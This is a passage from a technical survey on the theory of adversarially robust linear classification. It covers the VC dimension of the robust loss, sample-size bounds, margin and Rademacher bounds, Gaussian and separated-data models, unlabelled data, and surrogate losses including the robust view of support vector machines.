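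Min and Vidal determine the largest l2 attack that any classifier can withstand in their model while remaining highly accurate. They also prove that a two-layer network with a polynomial version of the ReLU activation reaches this limit when trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The network is trained without adversarial examples. In this model, ordinary training makes a suitable nonlinear network more robust than any linear classifier could be.

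For real images the best robust classifier is unknown, but the pairing bound of Bhagoji and colleagues sets a minimum for its robust error. They paired 2,000 training images from each of two classes and compared the bound with the robust error of adversarially trained networks. The networks' error was higher than the bound, and the gap widened as ε grew. Training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 for handwritten digits, 4.8 for clothing and 1.5 for small photographs. The gap was widest for the photographs. Their classes were the hardest for the adversary to pair off, yet training on them failed at the smallest radius.

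## How many examples are enough for any distribution

The optimal classifiers of the last section depend on μ and Σ, which a learner usually does not know. A learner with only n training examples can instead choose the hyperplane with the lowest robust error on the sample, meaning the smallest share of training points with margin at most ε. With enough examples, this hyperplane is nearly as good as the best one for the population, and a single bound on the number needed holds for every distribution. A later section covers whether a computer can find this hyperplane quickly.

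The argument uses uniform convergence. Suppose that, for every hyperplane at once, the robust error on the sample is within α/2 of the robust error on the population. Then the best hyperplane for the population has a robust error on the sample at most α/2 above its robust error on the population. The chosen hyperplane's robust error on the sample is no higher than that, and its robust error on the population is at most another α/2 higher. Its excess robust error over the best hyperplane is therefore at most α. Any sample may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee allows a failure probability δ (which stood for the perturbation in earlier sections).

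Without an adversary, the VC dimension of halfspaces, d + 1, determines how many examples uniform convergence requires. The robust loss at x depends on the classifier's output throughout the ball around x, so an adversary could in principle raise the number of examples required.

### The VC dimension of the robust loss

In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved that it does not. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with an α and a δ.) They replace each classifier with a corrupted version that outputs a third label, "always wrong", at every point the adversary can move across the boundary. For a halfspace, these points form a slab of width 2ε around the hyperplane. The ordinary error of the corrupted classifier equals the robust error of the original, so standard learning theory applies once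 the VC dimension of the robust loss is known. This dimension is the largest k for which some k labelled points can receive all 2^k patterns of robust loss, 0 or 1 at each point, as the hyperplane varies.

To see why k cannot exceed d + 1, fix k labelled points and take ‖w‖ = 1, which still allows every hyperplane. The margins mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) are linear in the d + 1 numbers that make up w and b, so the vector of margins always lies in a fixed subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If k > d + 1, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to that subspace. Choose the sign of v so that its entries add up to at least zero. Then every hyperplane satisfies

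Σ vᵢ(mᵢ − ε) = −ε Σ vᵢ ≤ 0.

Suppose a hyperplane were robustly correct at exactly the points where vᵢ > 0. Then mᵢ − ε would be positive at those points and zero or negative at the others. No term of the sum would be negative and at least one would be positive, which contradicts the inequality. So at least one pattern is impossible.

For example, suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line have labels +1, −1 and +1. Their margins always satisfy m₁ + 2m₂ + m₃ = 0, so no threshold classifies all three correctly, with or without an adversary. Without an adversary, no threshold misclassifies all three either. But with ε = 2, a threshold at 0.5 that labels larger numbers +1 has margins −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, which are all below ε, so its robust loss is 1 at every point. The adversary can make new patterns of losses possible, but it can never make every pattern possible.

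The bound d + 1 is exact, because linear classifiers can robustly label d + 1 suitable points in every possible way if the points are far apart compared with ε. The theorem also holds for any closed, convex and symmetric set of perturbations, including every l_p ball with p ≥ 1. If the adversary can move points without limit in k independent directions, the dimension falls to d + 1 − k, since only classifiers that ignore those directions can be robust. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) extends the upper bound to a setting that includes both adversarial test points and agents who all prefer the positive label.

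The proof still works if each point has its own radius εᵢ, but it needs more care if the shape of the perturbation set also varies. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study a linear classifier on text embeddings, where paraphrases can move some texts further than others and in different directions. In their local model, an attack with budget η can change the output at x when |w·x + b| < η√(wᵀS(x)w), where the matrix S(x) describes how far paraphrases move x in each direction. They also prove a distribution-free VC bound for this case. Squaring both sides makes the condition quadratic in w and b, so a linear-algebra argument shows that the VC dimension is at most of order d², compared with d + 1 for balls.

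### The sample size

Cullina and colleagues derive a sufficient sample size of order (D log(D/α) + log(1/δ))/α², where D is the VC dimension of the robust loss, and note that a technique called chaining can improve it. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* states the sharper version for halfspaces,

n of order (d + log(1/δ))/α².

This number of examples is of the same order as for ordinary learning. It is also necessary in the worst case, because a distribution can spread its points so widely that the adversary makes no difference.

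The constants are loose. With explicit constants and without chaining, the argument bounds the excess robust error by

√(2D ln(en/D)/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), where D = d + 1.

For d = 20 and α = δ = 0.05, this requires about 220,000 examples, while the expression (d + ln(1/δ))/α² is about 9,200. In the realizable setting, where some hyperplane has zero robust error, the sample size grows like 1/α instead of 1/α², up to a logarithmic factor. With about 9,700 examples, a standard bound then guarantees that any hyperplane with no robust errors on the sample has a robust error of at most 0.05.

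An easy distribution may need far fewer examples. In the Gaussian class model with d = 20, Σ = I, ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 0.5 and balanced classes, 30 examples are enough for the same α and δ if the learner uses the average of yx as its weight vector.

The theorem compares worst cases, so robust learning may still need many more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, cite an example from Schmidt and colleagues with two classes, each a spherical Gaussian. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning there, but robust learning needs at least order √d/log d. This is consistent with the theorem because both numbers are below the worst-case bound. The next section covers rates for particular distributions.

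The theorem also concerns only the excess robust error over that of the best hyperplane, which may itself be high. Nor does it explain why robust accuracy often drops sharply between training and test data in deep learning. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) point out this drop in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* and mention a network with about 96% robust accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images.

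### Why halfspaces are easier than other classes

For other classes, the adversary can raise the VC dimension without limit. Montasser and colleagues construct an example from m points whose perturbation balls do not overlap. Each string of m bits has one classifier, which outputs +1 everywhere except at one location in the ball of each point whose bit is 1. No two classifiers share such a location. If a classifier outputs −1 at two locations, every other classifier outputs +1 at both, so no classifier separates them. Otherwise, no classifier outputs −1 at both. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1. But if all m points have the correct label +1, a classifier's robust losses on them equal its bits, so all 2^m patterns occur.

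Every proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the class, fails on a variant of this class. The variant uses 3m points and keeps only the classifiers that are vulnerable at exactly m of them. The data are uniform over the 2m points where one hidden classifier is safe, all with label +1. The constant classifier +1 would solve the problem, but a proper learner cannot output it because it is not in the class. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the 2m points, and whatever classifier it outputs is vulnerable at m of the 3m points. For some choice of the hidden classifier, the output's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

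Montasser and colleagues also proved that finite VC dimension is enough if the learner may output a function outside the class. Their bound on the number of examples is roughly the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of points and classifiers, and it can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. For halfspaces, both dimensions are of order d, so this bound grows like d², whereas the direct argument gives a proper learner and a bound that grows like d.

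Two papers from 2026 removed the dual dimension from the sample size. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains many robust error minimisers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Voting helps because minimisers that are vulnerable near the same point may fail at different perturbations, and the vote fails only at perturbations where at least half of them fail. In the example above, no two classifiers fail at the same location, so the vote is +1 everywhere unless a single classifier accounts for at least half the votes.

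Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use resamples that keep each example with probability one half. For any class of VC dimension D and any perturbation sets, their method needs a number of examples of the optimal order, which is (D + log(1/δ))/α in the realizable setting and (D + log(1/δ))/α² in the agnostic one. In the worst case over distributions, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning for any class, not just halfspaces. The method achieves this with a more complicated classifier. Montasser proved that a learner relying on a robust error minimiser may have to call it as many times as the dual VC dimension, however much data it has.

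In the realizable setting, the new results improve the usual sample size bound for halfspaces under l2 attack only slightly, by removing a logarithm. The learner that achieves this outputs a vote among halfspaces, which is generally not a halfspace and has no simple margin formula.

### Bounds that depend on margins instead of dimension

The VC bound is useless when d is larger than n, yet support vector machines often work well then. One reason is that only a limited number of points of bounded norm can be separated with a large margin under every labelling. Suppose k points lie within distance M of the origin, and for each of the 2^k labellings, some w of length 1 with b = 0 gives every point a margin of at least ε. Summing the margins gives kε ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ for every labelling. Over random labels, the mean square of the right-hand side is at most kM², so some labelling has kε ≤ √k·M, which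 gives k ≤ (M/ε)². With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, k is at most 100 in any dimension. Montasser and colleagues note that the largest such k, the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε, gives a lower bound on the sample size for robust learning.

Upper bounds that don't depend on the dimension usually rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Let s₁, …, sₙ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class is the largest value of (1/n)Σ sᵢf(xᵢ, yᵢ) over all f in the class, averaged over the signs. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the standard generalisation proof into three steps. The first shows that the largest gap between sample and population error concentrates around its mean, the second introduces the random signs through symmetrisation, and the third reduces the problem to the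 complexity.

Consider weights with ‖w‖ ≤ W and b = 0. An l2 adversary lowers each functional margin yᵢ(w·xᵢ) by ε‖w‖, so the robust complexity is the average of

max over ‖w‖ ≤ W of (w·u − εz‖w‖), where u = (1/n)Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ and z = (1/n)Σ sᵢ.

For any given length, the best w points along u, so the maximum is W·max(0, ‖u‖ − εz). This is at most W‖u‖ + Wε·max(0, −z). If the data lie within distance M of the origin, ‖u‖ averages at most M/√n. The positive part of −z averages at most 1/(2√n), so

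robust complexity ≤ WM/√n + Wε/(2√n).

The first term bounds the ordinary complexity, the second is what the adversary adds, and neither contains d. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, derive the same extra term and show that the robust complexity is at least as large as both the ordinary complexity and Wε/(2√2·√n). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, write the bound as order (M + ε)W/√n, as one would expect for data in a ball of radius M + ε.

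The extra term arises only because the weight vectors can differ in length. If every w has length W, the adversary lowers all functional margins by the same amount, εW. The term −εWz then averages to zero, and the robust complexity equals the ordinary one. Since the robust 0-1 loss depends only on the hyperplane, fixing ‖w‖ = 1 avoids the extra term. The extra term remains for surrogate losses because they depend on ‖w‖.

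To turn the complexity into a bound on robust error, choose a margin level γ > ε in advance and use a loss that is 1 up to margin ε and falls linearly to 0 at γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length 1 then satisfies

err_ε(w, 0) ≤ (share of training points with margin below γ) + 2M/((γ − ε)√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For example, let M = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.15, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000. The last two terms add to about 0.067. If 2% of the training points have margin below 0.15, the robust error is at most 8.7% in any dimension. The corresponding VC bound on the gap between training and population error is also about 0.07 for d = 20, but 0.82 for d = 10,000.

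The margin bound can still depend on the dimension d through the length of the inputs. Standard normal inputs typically have length about √d, so with γ − ε fixed, the middle term grows like √(d/n). The margin bound is much better than the VC bound only if many points have margins that are a substantial fraction of their length.

The 1/√n rate is also slower than necessary when few training points have margin below γ. For standard error, *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) gives the first bound that is asymptotically tight in the tradeoff among the margin, the share of training points that attain it, the failure probability and the sample size. For varying perturbation sets, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a margin bound that depends on the trace of S(x), which is the total sensitivity to paraphrases over all directions.

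### Matching the norms

The l2 case is favourable because an l2 adversary can change the score by the same amount, ε‖w‖₂, for all weight vectors of the same l2 length. Under l∞ perturbations, the score can change by ε‖w‖₁, and for vectors of l2 length 1, ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1 to √d. Yin and colleagues proved that under l∞ perturbations the extra term for l2-bounded weights is of order εW√(d/n), and that the resulting bound on the complexity can be improved by at most a constant factor.

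Awasthi and colleagues cover all combinations. If the l_p norm of w is at most W and the adversary has an l_r budget of ε, the extra term is at most

εW/(2√n) · max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

| Perturbation | Bound on weights | Dimension factor | Value at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | l1 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | l∞ | √d | 100 |
| l∞ | l1 | 1 | 1 |
| l∞ | l2 | √d | 100 |
| l∞ | l∞ | d | 10,000 |

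The factor disappears when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore suggest regularising with the dual of the perturbation norm, which is l2 for l2 attacks and l1 for l∞ attacks. The bound in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* has a similar form for more general norms, with one term for the standard error and another that grows with ε and depends on the dual norm. In experiments on handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that an l1 penalty could reduce the gap between robust training and test error under l∞ attack, and that the gap grew with the dimension.

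Part of the factor √d for l∞ attacks on l2-bounded weights reflects a stronger adversary. An l∞ budget of ε allows perturbations of l2 length up to ε√d, and an l2 adversary with that radius would have the same extra term. An l1 bound on the weights helps against l∞ attacks because it excludes classifiers with large weights on many coordinates. If the best classifier is one of these, the l1 bound may raise the overall robust error even though it narrows the gap between training and test error.

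## How many examples Gaussian and well-separated data require

Although the worst-case VC bounds are of the same order with and without an adversary, robust learning can need many more examples on a particular distribution. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example, which uses balanced Gaussian classes with covariance σ²I and ‖μ‖ = √d, where σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

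With a single labelled example (x, y), the classifier with weight vector yx then has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability, in any dimension. Robust accuracy requires more examples. Against l∞ perturbations of size ε, up to 1/4, the classifier whose weight vector is the average of yx over the sample reaches a robust error of 1% after order ε²√d examples. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), no learning algorithm gets a robust error much below one half with fewer than order ε²√d/log d examples.

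The lower bound comes from how much a learner can infer about μ from n examples. Suppose μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best estimate of μ is then z, the sample average shrunk by the factor n/(n + σ²). Given these examples, new positive points are normally distributed around z and new negative points around −z, with the same covariance. If z fits inside the perturbation ball, the adversary can subtract yz from every point, which gives the two classes the same distribution. The same two perturbations, −z and z, work against every learner and every test point.

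This result is about l∞ perturbations, and the logarithm in the bound matters at moderate dimensions. For example, with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and an l∞ radius of 0.5, the lower bound does not rule out learning from one example.

### The same gap under l2 perturbations

The l2 version is easier to calculate. Let ŵ be the average of yᵢxᵢ, which equals μ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. In high dimensions the noise has length close to σ√(d/n) and is nearly perpendicular to μ. When ‖μ‖ = √d, the distance from each class mean to the learned hyperplane is therefore about

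ŵ·μ/‖ŵ‖ ≈ ‖μ‖/√(1 + σ²/n).

The standard error is Φ of minus this distance divided by σ, and the robust error follows after subtracting ε from the distance. With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 50, a typical sample gives these values:

| Examples n | Angle between ŵ and μ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79° | 0.004% | about 100% |
| 4 | 68° | below 0.001% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 59° | below 0.001% | 39% |
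| 16 | 51° | below 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 45° | below 0.001% | 0.002% |

After one example, ŵ points in almost the wrong direction, but the class means are still 19.6 from the hyperplane, nearly four standard deviations. An adversary with a budget of 50 easily covers that distance. To bring the robust error below one half, the cosine of the angle must exceed ε/‖μ‖, which here means an angle below 60°. This requires

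n > σ²ε²/(‖μ‖² − ε²),

or about 8.3 examples. If σ grows like d^(1/4) and ε is a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖, the right-hand side grows like √d, while one example continues to give the same standard error.

No other learner can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues' argument also works with the l2 norm, where the guess z has length close to √d/√(1 + σ²/n), the same expression as above. With eight examples, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 49%, averaged over μ. The logarithm disappears because the length of a normal vector, unlike its largest coordinate, stays close to √d.

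A perturbation radius of ε = 10 is large, half the distance from the origin to a class mean, yet training on one example gives a robust error of about 3%.

### Binary features

Schmidt and colleagues show that the gap can also depend on the type of classifier. In their second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches a hidden pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for standard accuracy. Linear classifiers need on the order of √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to withstand l∞ perturbations comparable to the average signal per feature. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any l∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after one example.

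Rounding helps less against l2 perturbations, because the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few features. Suppose d = 10,000 and each feature agrees with the pattern 60% of the time. After one example, a typical test point has a score of 400 and lies at distance 4 from the hyperplane. With rounding, the adversary must flip 200 features by changing each by at least 1, which takes a perturbation of length about 14. A typical point lies at distance 20 from the hyperplane that uses the true pattern, so rounding provides much of the robustness that a linear classifier would need many more examples to gain.

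Their experiments on image networks, all with l∞ attacks, follow a similar pattern. On more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no clear difference on small colour photographs.

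### Sharp rates for Gaussian classes

Dan and colleagues ask how quickly the excess robust error falls as n grows, for any covariance matrix and any norm. Their answer depends on the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r = 2s*, where Φ(−s*) is the lowest attainable robust error, as in the section on the best robust classifier. Their learner estimates that classifier in three steps:

1. Compute μ̂, the average of yᵢxᵢ, and the sample covariance Σ̂ = (1/n)Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ − μ̂μ̂ᵀ.
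2. Find the shift ẑ of length at most ε that minimises (μ̂ − ẑ)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).
3. Output the weight vector ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).

For l2 perturbations with ε < ‖μ̂‖, the earlier formula gives ŵ = (Σ̂ + τI)⁻¹μ̂, with τ chosen as before. This learner's excess robust error is at most of order r·exp(−r²/8)·d/n. No learner can guarantee excess robust error below exp(−(1/8 + o(1))r²)·d/n for every distribution with the same r, where the o(1) term vanishes as r grows.

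The published abstract by Dan and colleagues instead has exp(−r²/2), which is correct only if r is defined without the factor of 2. The preprint, the full conference paper and the conference slides all include the factor and have exp(−r²/8). In terms of s*, both versions give exp(−s*²/2).

The proof of the lower bound needs a small correction. It compares the robust problem with an ordinary one whose class means are closer together, and shows that any fixed classifier has at least as much excess error on the robust problem. But a learner in the robust problem trains on the original classes, whose means are further apart, so it can estimate the direction of μ more accurately. The bound still holds because it concerns the worst case over all covariance matrices. Scaling up the ordinary problem's means and noise together makes a fixed perturbation radius negligible by comparison, so the two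 training sets become almost indistinguishable. The bound therefore does not show that every problem with a given r is equally hard.

With l2 perturbations and a known covariance Σ = I, a direct calculation gives the constant as well. The learner then only needs the direction of μ̂, and the squared angle between μ̂ and μ is about (d − 1)/(n‖μ‖²) for large n. Writing φ for the standard normal density, this gives

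excess robust error ≈ φ(‖μ‖ − ε)(d − 1)/(2n‖μ‖).

Setting ε = 0 gives the excess standard error. For d = 20, ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the excess error is 0.062 percentage points with the adversary and 0.026 without, so robust learning needs 2.4 times as many examples to reach the same excess error.

The lowest attainable error is also higher with an adversary (6.7%) than without one (2.3%). The excess error is 0.9% of that minimum with the adversary and 1.1% without, so robust learning is slightly faster by this measure. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) draws a similar conclusion about the general rates. In both problems the excess is roughly the lowest attainable error times d/n, and the two excesses differ because the minimum errors differ.

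These rates describe the late stage of learning, when the angle is already small. They are of little use for the early stage that Schmidt and colleagues study. For n = 25 in the table above, the formula gives an excess robust error below 10⁻²⁰, but the true value is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

### When averaging is not enough

Dan and colleagues also compare their three-step learner with simple averaging in a simulation. They use 50 dimensions, Σ = I, an l∞ radius of 0.1, and a mean with one large coordinate and 49 coordinates equal to the radius. The adversary can erase all the small coordinates, so the best robust classifier ignores them, but averaging still gives them weight. With up to 12,800 examples and ten repetitions per setting, the excess robust error of the three-step learner approaches zero, while that of averaging levels off.

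The formula for robust error gives the limit that averaging's error approaches as the number of examples grows. When the large coordinate exceeds the radius by 0.5, 1 or 2, this limit is about 6.4, 4.1 or 0.6 percentage points above the minimum. The first two gaps are substantial, and more data would not close them.

Under l2 perturbations with Σ = I, averaging has no such limit, because the best direction is μ at every radius below ‖μ‖. The limit returns when the variances are unequal, as in the earlier example with μ = (2, 0.2), Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and ε = 0.5, where averaging converges to a robust error of 6.5% and the minimum is 6.2%.

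### Separated classes

Gaussian classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead study data for which some hyperplane has zero robust error. If the ratio of the data's diameter to the largest attainable margin is bounded, the max-margin classifier trained on n examples has an expected standard error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension d. They prove that for every learner and every n, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust error of at least order d/n. The result holds for every l_p norm with p > 1, including l2.

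One construction places the classes so that any hyperplane in the gap between them gives standard accuracy, but only one is robust at radius ε. To find that hyperplane, a learner must see examples close to the edges of both classes, and the number it needs grows with the dimension.

A simpler distribution shows the same effect. It has d + 1 coordinates, and each coordinate j after the first has a hidden sign sⱼ = ±1. For each such j, there is a positive point with the value a in the first coordinate, sⱼa in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Its mirror image through the origin is a negative point. Each such pair has probability 1/n, where n is at least d. The remaining probability is on the positive point (2a, 0, …, 0) and its negative mirror image.

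The first coordinate alone classifies everything correctly, with a smallest margin of a. Tilting the hyperplane slightly according to all the hidden signs raises the smallest margin to a√(1 + 1/d). If ε lies between these two values, a hyperplane must tilt the right way in coordinate j to be robust on pair j. A learner that has seen neither point of the pair can only guess the direction. For large n, about 37% of the pairs are missing from the sample, so every learner's robust error, averaged over the possible signs, is at least about 0.18d/n.

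The max-margin classifier without an offset does not tilt towards unseen pairs, so its robust error is about 0.37d/n. With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, that is about 3.7%, even though its standard error is zero after a single example.

If the adversary is slightly weaker, with ε = 0.9a, the same max-margin classifier is robust on every point once the sample includes five of the pairs, however large d is.

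Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a general version of this with an adversarial form of the perceptron. The algorithm starts with w = 0. For each training example in turn, it finds the worst perturbed point x + δ under the current w. If the classifier gets that point wrong, the algorithm adds y(x + δ) to w.

Suppose the data lie within distance M of the origin and some hyperplane through the origin has margin at least γ > ε on every point. The perturbed points then have length at most M + ε and margin at least γ − ε under that hyperplane. The classical perceptron argument limits the number of updates to

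((M + ε)/(γ − ε))²,

whatever the dimension. With M = 1 and γ = 0.2, the limit is 25 updates when ε = 0, 121 when ε = 0.1 and about 14,000 when ε = 0.19. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the expected robust error is of order 1/n, with a constant that depends in a similar way on the squared ratio of the perturbed data's diameter to γ − ε. So the dimension matters when ε is almost as large as the best margin, but not when there is room to spare. They also extend the algorithm to kernel classifiers, which are linear in a transformed space.

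### When more data widens the gap

More training examples do not always narrow the gap in test loss between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies this gap for Gaussian classes, l∞ perturbations, weights between −W and W, and the linear loss −y(w·x). It defines the gap as the adversarially trained classifier's loss on unperturbed test data minus the ordinary classifier's. The gap therefore measures how much adversarial training worsens standard performance, not robust error.

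With this loss, training treats each coordinate separately. Let uⱼ be the average of y times coordinate j over the sample. Ordinary training gives the coordinate a weight of W times the sign of uⱼ. Adversarial training gives it the same weight if |uⱼ| > ε and zero otherwise. (A lemma in the paper reverses the sign of the weight in the second case, which doubles the gap but does not affect when it rises or falls.)

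For one coordinate with mean 1, standard deviation 2, W = 1 and ε = 0.9, the expected gap is 0.03 with one training example, because ordinary training often gets the sign wrong too. The gap rises to 0.39 at 25 examples, as ordinary training improves while adversarial training still discards the coordinate almost half the time. It then falls to 0.16 at 400 examples and 0.02 at 1,600.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap always rises at first and eventually falls to zero if ε is smaller than every nonzero coordinate of μ. If ε exceeds every coordinate, the gap keeps rising towards a positive limit. In that case, however, the adversary can erase the entire difference between the classes, so no classifier has a robust error below one half.

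According to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), more data consistently helps an adversarially trained model against a weak adversary and eventually hurts it against a strong one. Against adversaries of intermediate strength, the test loss can fall, rise and fall again as data is added. More data eventually hurts in the one-coordinate example at ε = 1.1, where the average weight, ideally 1, rises from 0.33 with one training example to 0.42 with 16, then falls to 0.16 with 400. Small samples are noisy enough for uⱼ to exceed ε by chance, but larger samples reveal that the signal is below ε.

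The l2 version is more abrupt. If we limit ‖w‖ rather than each weight, adversarial training with the linear loss gives the same classifier as ordinary training when the average of yx is longer than ε, and w = 0 otherwise. Noise lengthens this average, especially in small samples, so when ε > ‖μ‖, adversarial training can return the ordinary classifier on small samples but gives w = 0 on large ones. When ε < ‖μ‖, the average is almost always long enough in high dimensions, and the gap is practically zero even with few examples.

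### Unlabelled examples

Even when robustness needs more examples, the extra examples may not need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves this for the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, using self-training. The learner averages yx over a small labelled sample, uses the resulting classifier to label a larger unlabelled sample, then averages yx over the larger sample using the predicted labels.

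The table for l2 perturbations shows why this works. A classifier trained on one labelled example has a standard error of 0.004%, so it would almost always label 24 more points correctly. The learner can then reach the 0.002% robust error in the last row with one label instead of 25.

The theorem holds with much less accurate labels. It starts with n₀ labelled examples, enough for a standard error of at most one third, and requires order n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones to reduce the l∞ robust error to 0.1%. Wrong labels shrink the signal in the second average but do not change its direction, and the noise averages out as the unlabelled sample grows. The total number of examples is at most a constant factor larger than with full labelling. Irrelevant data increase the number more. If only a share a of the unlabelled points comes from the two classes and the rest is pure noise, the number of relevant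 points needed grows by a factor of 1/a, and the total by 1/a².

Unlabelled data also made image networks more robust. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under the strongest l∞ attacks tested to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images. Certified accuracy under l2 perturbations was about 5 points higher than with the same method trained on labelled data alone. On the house numbers, removing the labels from 531,000 additional images lowered robust accuracy by at most one point. The second stage of training had to be adversarial, though. Ordinary self-training on the same CIFAR-10 images gave 96.4% standard accuracy but no robustness.

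Unlabelled points would also help with the separated distribution above, where one labelled example is enough to label every other point correctly and each new point reveals a hidden sign.

### When robustness needs more data

Whether robustness needs more data depends mainly on how precisely the learner must know the direction of the best hyperplane. A classifier can often reach good standard accuracy despite a large error in direction, but not good robust accuracy when ε is a sizeable fraction of the distance between high-dimensional, noisy classes, or almost equal to the largest margin of separated ones. In those cases, the number of examples needed for robust learning can grow with √d or d, while the number needed for standard learning does not depend on d. When ε is well below the margin, or when d is small compared with n and the classes overlap, robust learning usually needs only a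 constant factor more examples.

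## Training losses that stand in for the robust 0-1 loss

The distribution-free guarantees assume that the learner finds the hyperplane with the fewest training margins at or below ε. Minimising that count is computationally hard in general, as a later section explains, so most learners minimise a surrogate loss φ at the worst perturbation of each example. For a decreasing φ, the training objective is then

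L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ φ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖).

If φ is also convex, so is L. The expression inside φ is concave because it is a linear function of w and b minus a multiple of a norm, and a decreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. Dobriban and colleagues point out that this makes the objective efficient to minimise. For convex losses that do not decrease everywhere, such as squared error, the maximum loss over perturbations is still convex, because the loss is convex in w and b for each fixed perturbation and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

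A small L also limits the robust error on the training sample. Whenever the adversary can fool the classifier at an example, the expression inside φ is at most zero, so the loss there is at least φ(0). The robust training error is therefore at most L/φ(0), where φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss and about 0.69 for the logistic loss. If some hyperplane gives every example a margin above ε, scaling up its w and b drives both losses to zero, so minimising L also removes all robust training errors. The next section covers gradient descent in this case.

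When no hyperplane is robust on every example, minimizing a convex loss can give a poor classifier. Suppose x is a single number, b = 0 and ε = 0.1, and yx is 0.2 for 90% of the examples and −1 for the rest. The classifier w = 1 has a robust error of 10%. For small w, L changes by about φ′(0)(w·u − ε‖w‖), where u is the average of yx. Since φ′(0) is negative and L is convex, L cannot fall below its value at w = 0 if ‖u‖ ≤ ε. Here the few examples far on the wrong side bring u down to 0.08, so minimizing either the hinge or the logistic loss gives w = 0, which ignores the input.

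### The adversary behind the support vector machine

A support vector machine for overlapping classes minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of w. The penalty resembles the term ε‖w‖, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove an exact equivalence. Their adversary, however, has one budget c for the whole training set, Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c, and may divide it among the examples in any way. If no hyperplane classifies every training example correctly, the largest total hinge loss this adversary can cause is

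Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖.

This holds because, when the data are not separable, every hyperplane has at least one example on the wrong side or on the boundary. The hinge loss is already rising there, so using the whole budget on that example adds exactly c‖w‖. No other way of dividing the budget adds more, because moving an example by a distance r raises its loss by at most r‖w‖. On separable data the formula is only an upper bound, since the budget may be too small to make any example's hinge loss positive.

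The penalty in the theorem is the norm ‖w‖. Support vector machines usually penalise ‖w‖² instead, which gives the same family of solutions but at different values of the penalty coefficient.

Bao and colleagues summarise the theorem as if each example had its own ball, but that adversary leads to a different objective. With separate balls of radius ε, the penalty ε‖w‖ is inside each hinge, so examples with a functional margin above 1 + ε‖w‖ contribute nothing. For example, with 100 examples, ε = 0.01 and c = 1, both adversaries have the same total budget. The shared budget adds ‖w‖ to the loss. If 20 examples have functional margins below 1 and the rest have margins above 1 + ε‖w‖, the separate balls add only 0.2‖w‖. In general, a support vector machine with c = nε minimises an upper bound on nL.

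Xu and colleagues regard separate balls as too pessimistic for noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. Covering all the shared-budget attacks with separate balls requires a radius of c for each example, which allows a total disturbance of nc. But an adversary who attacks every test point does push each one in its worst direction, and the robust error measures how often the classifier fails under that attack.

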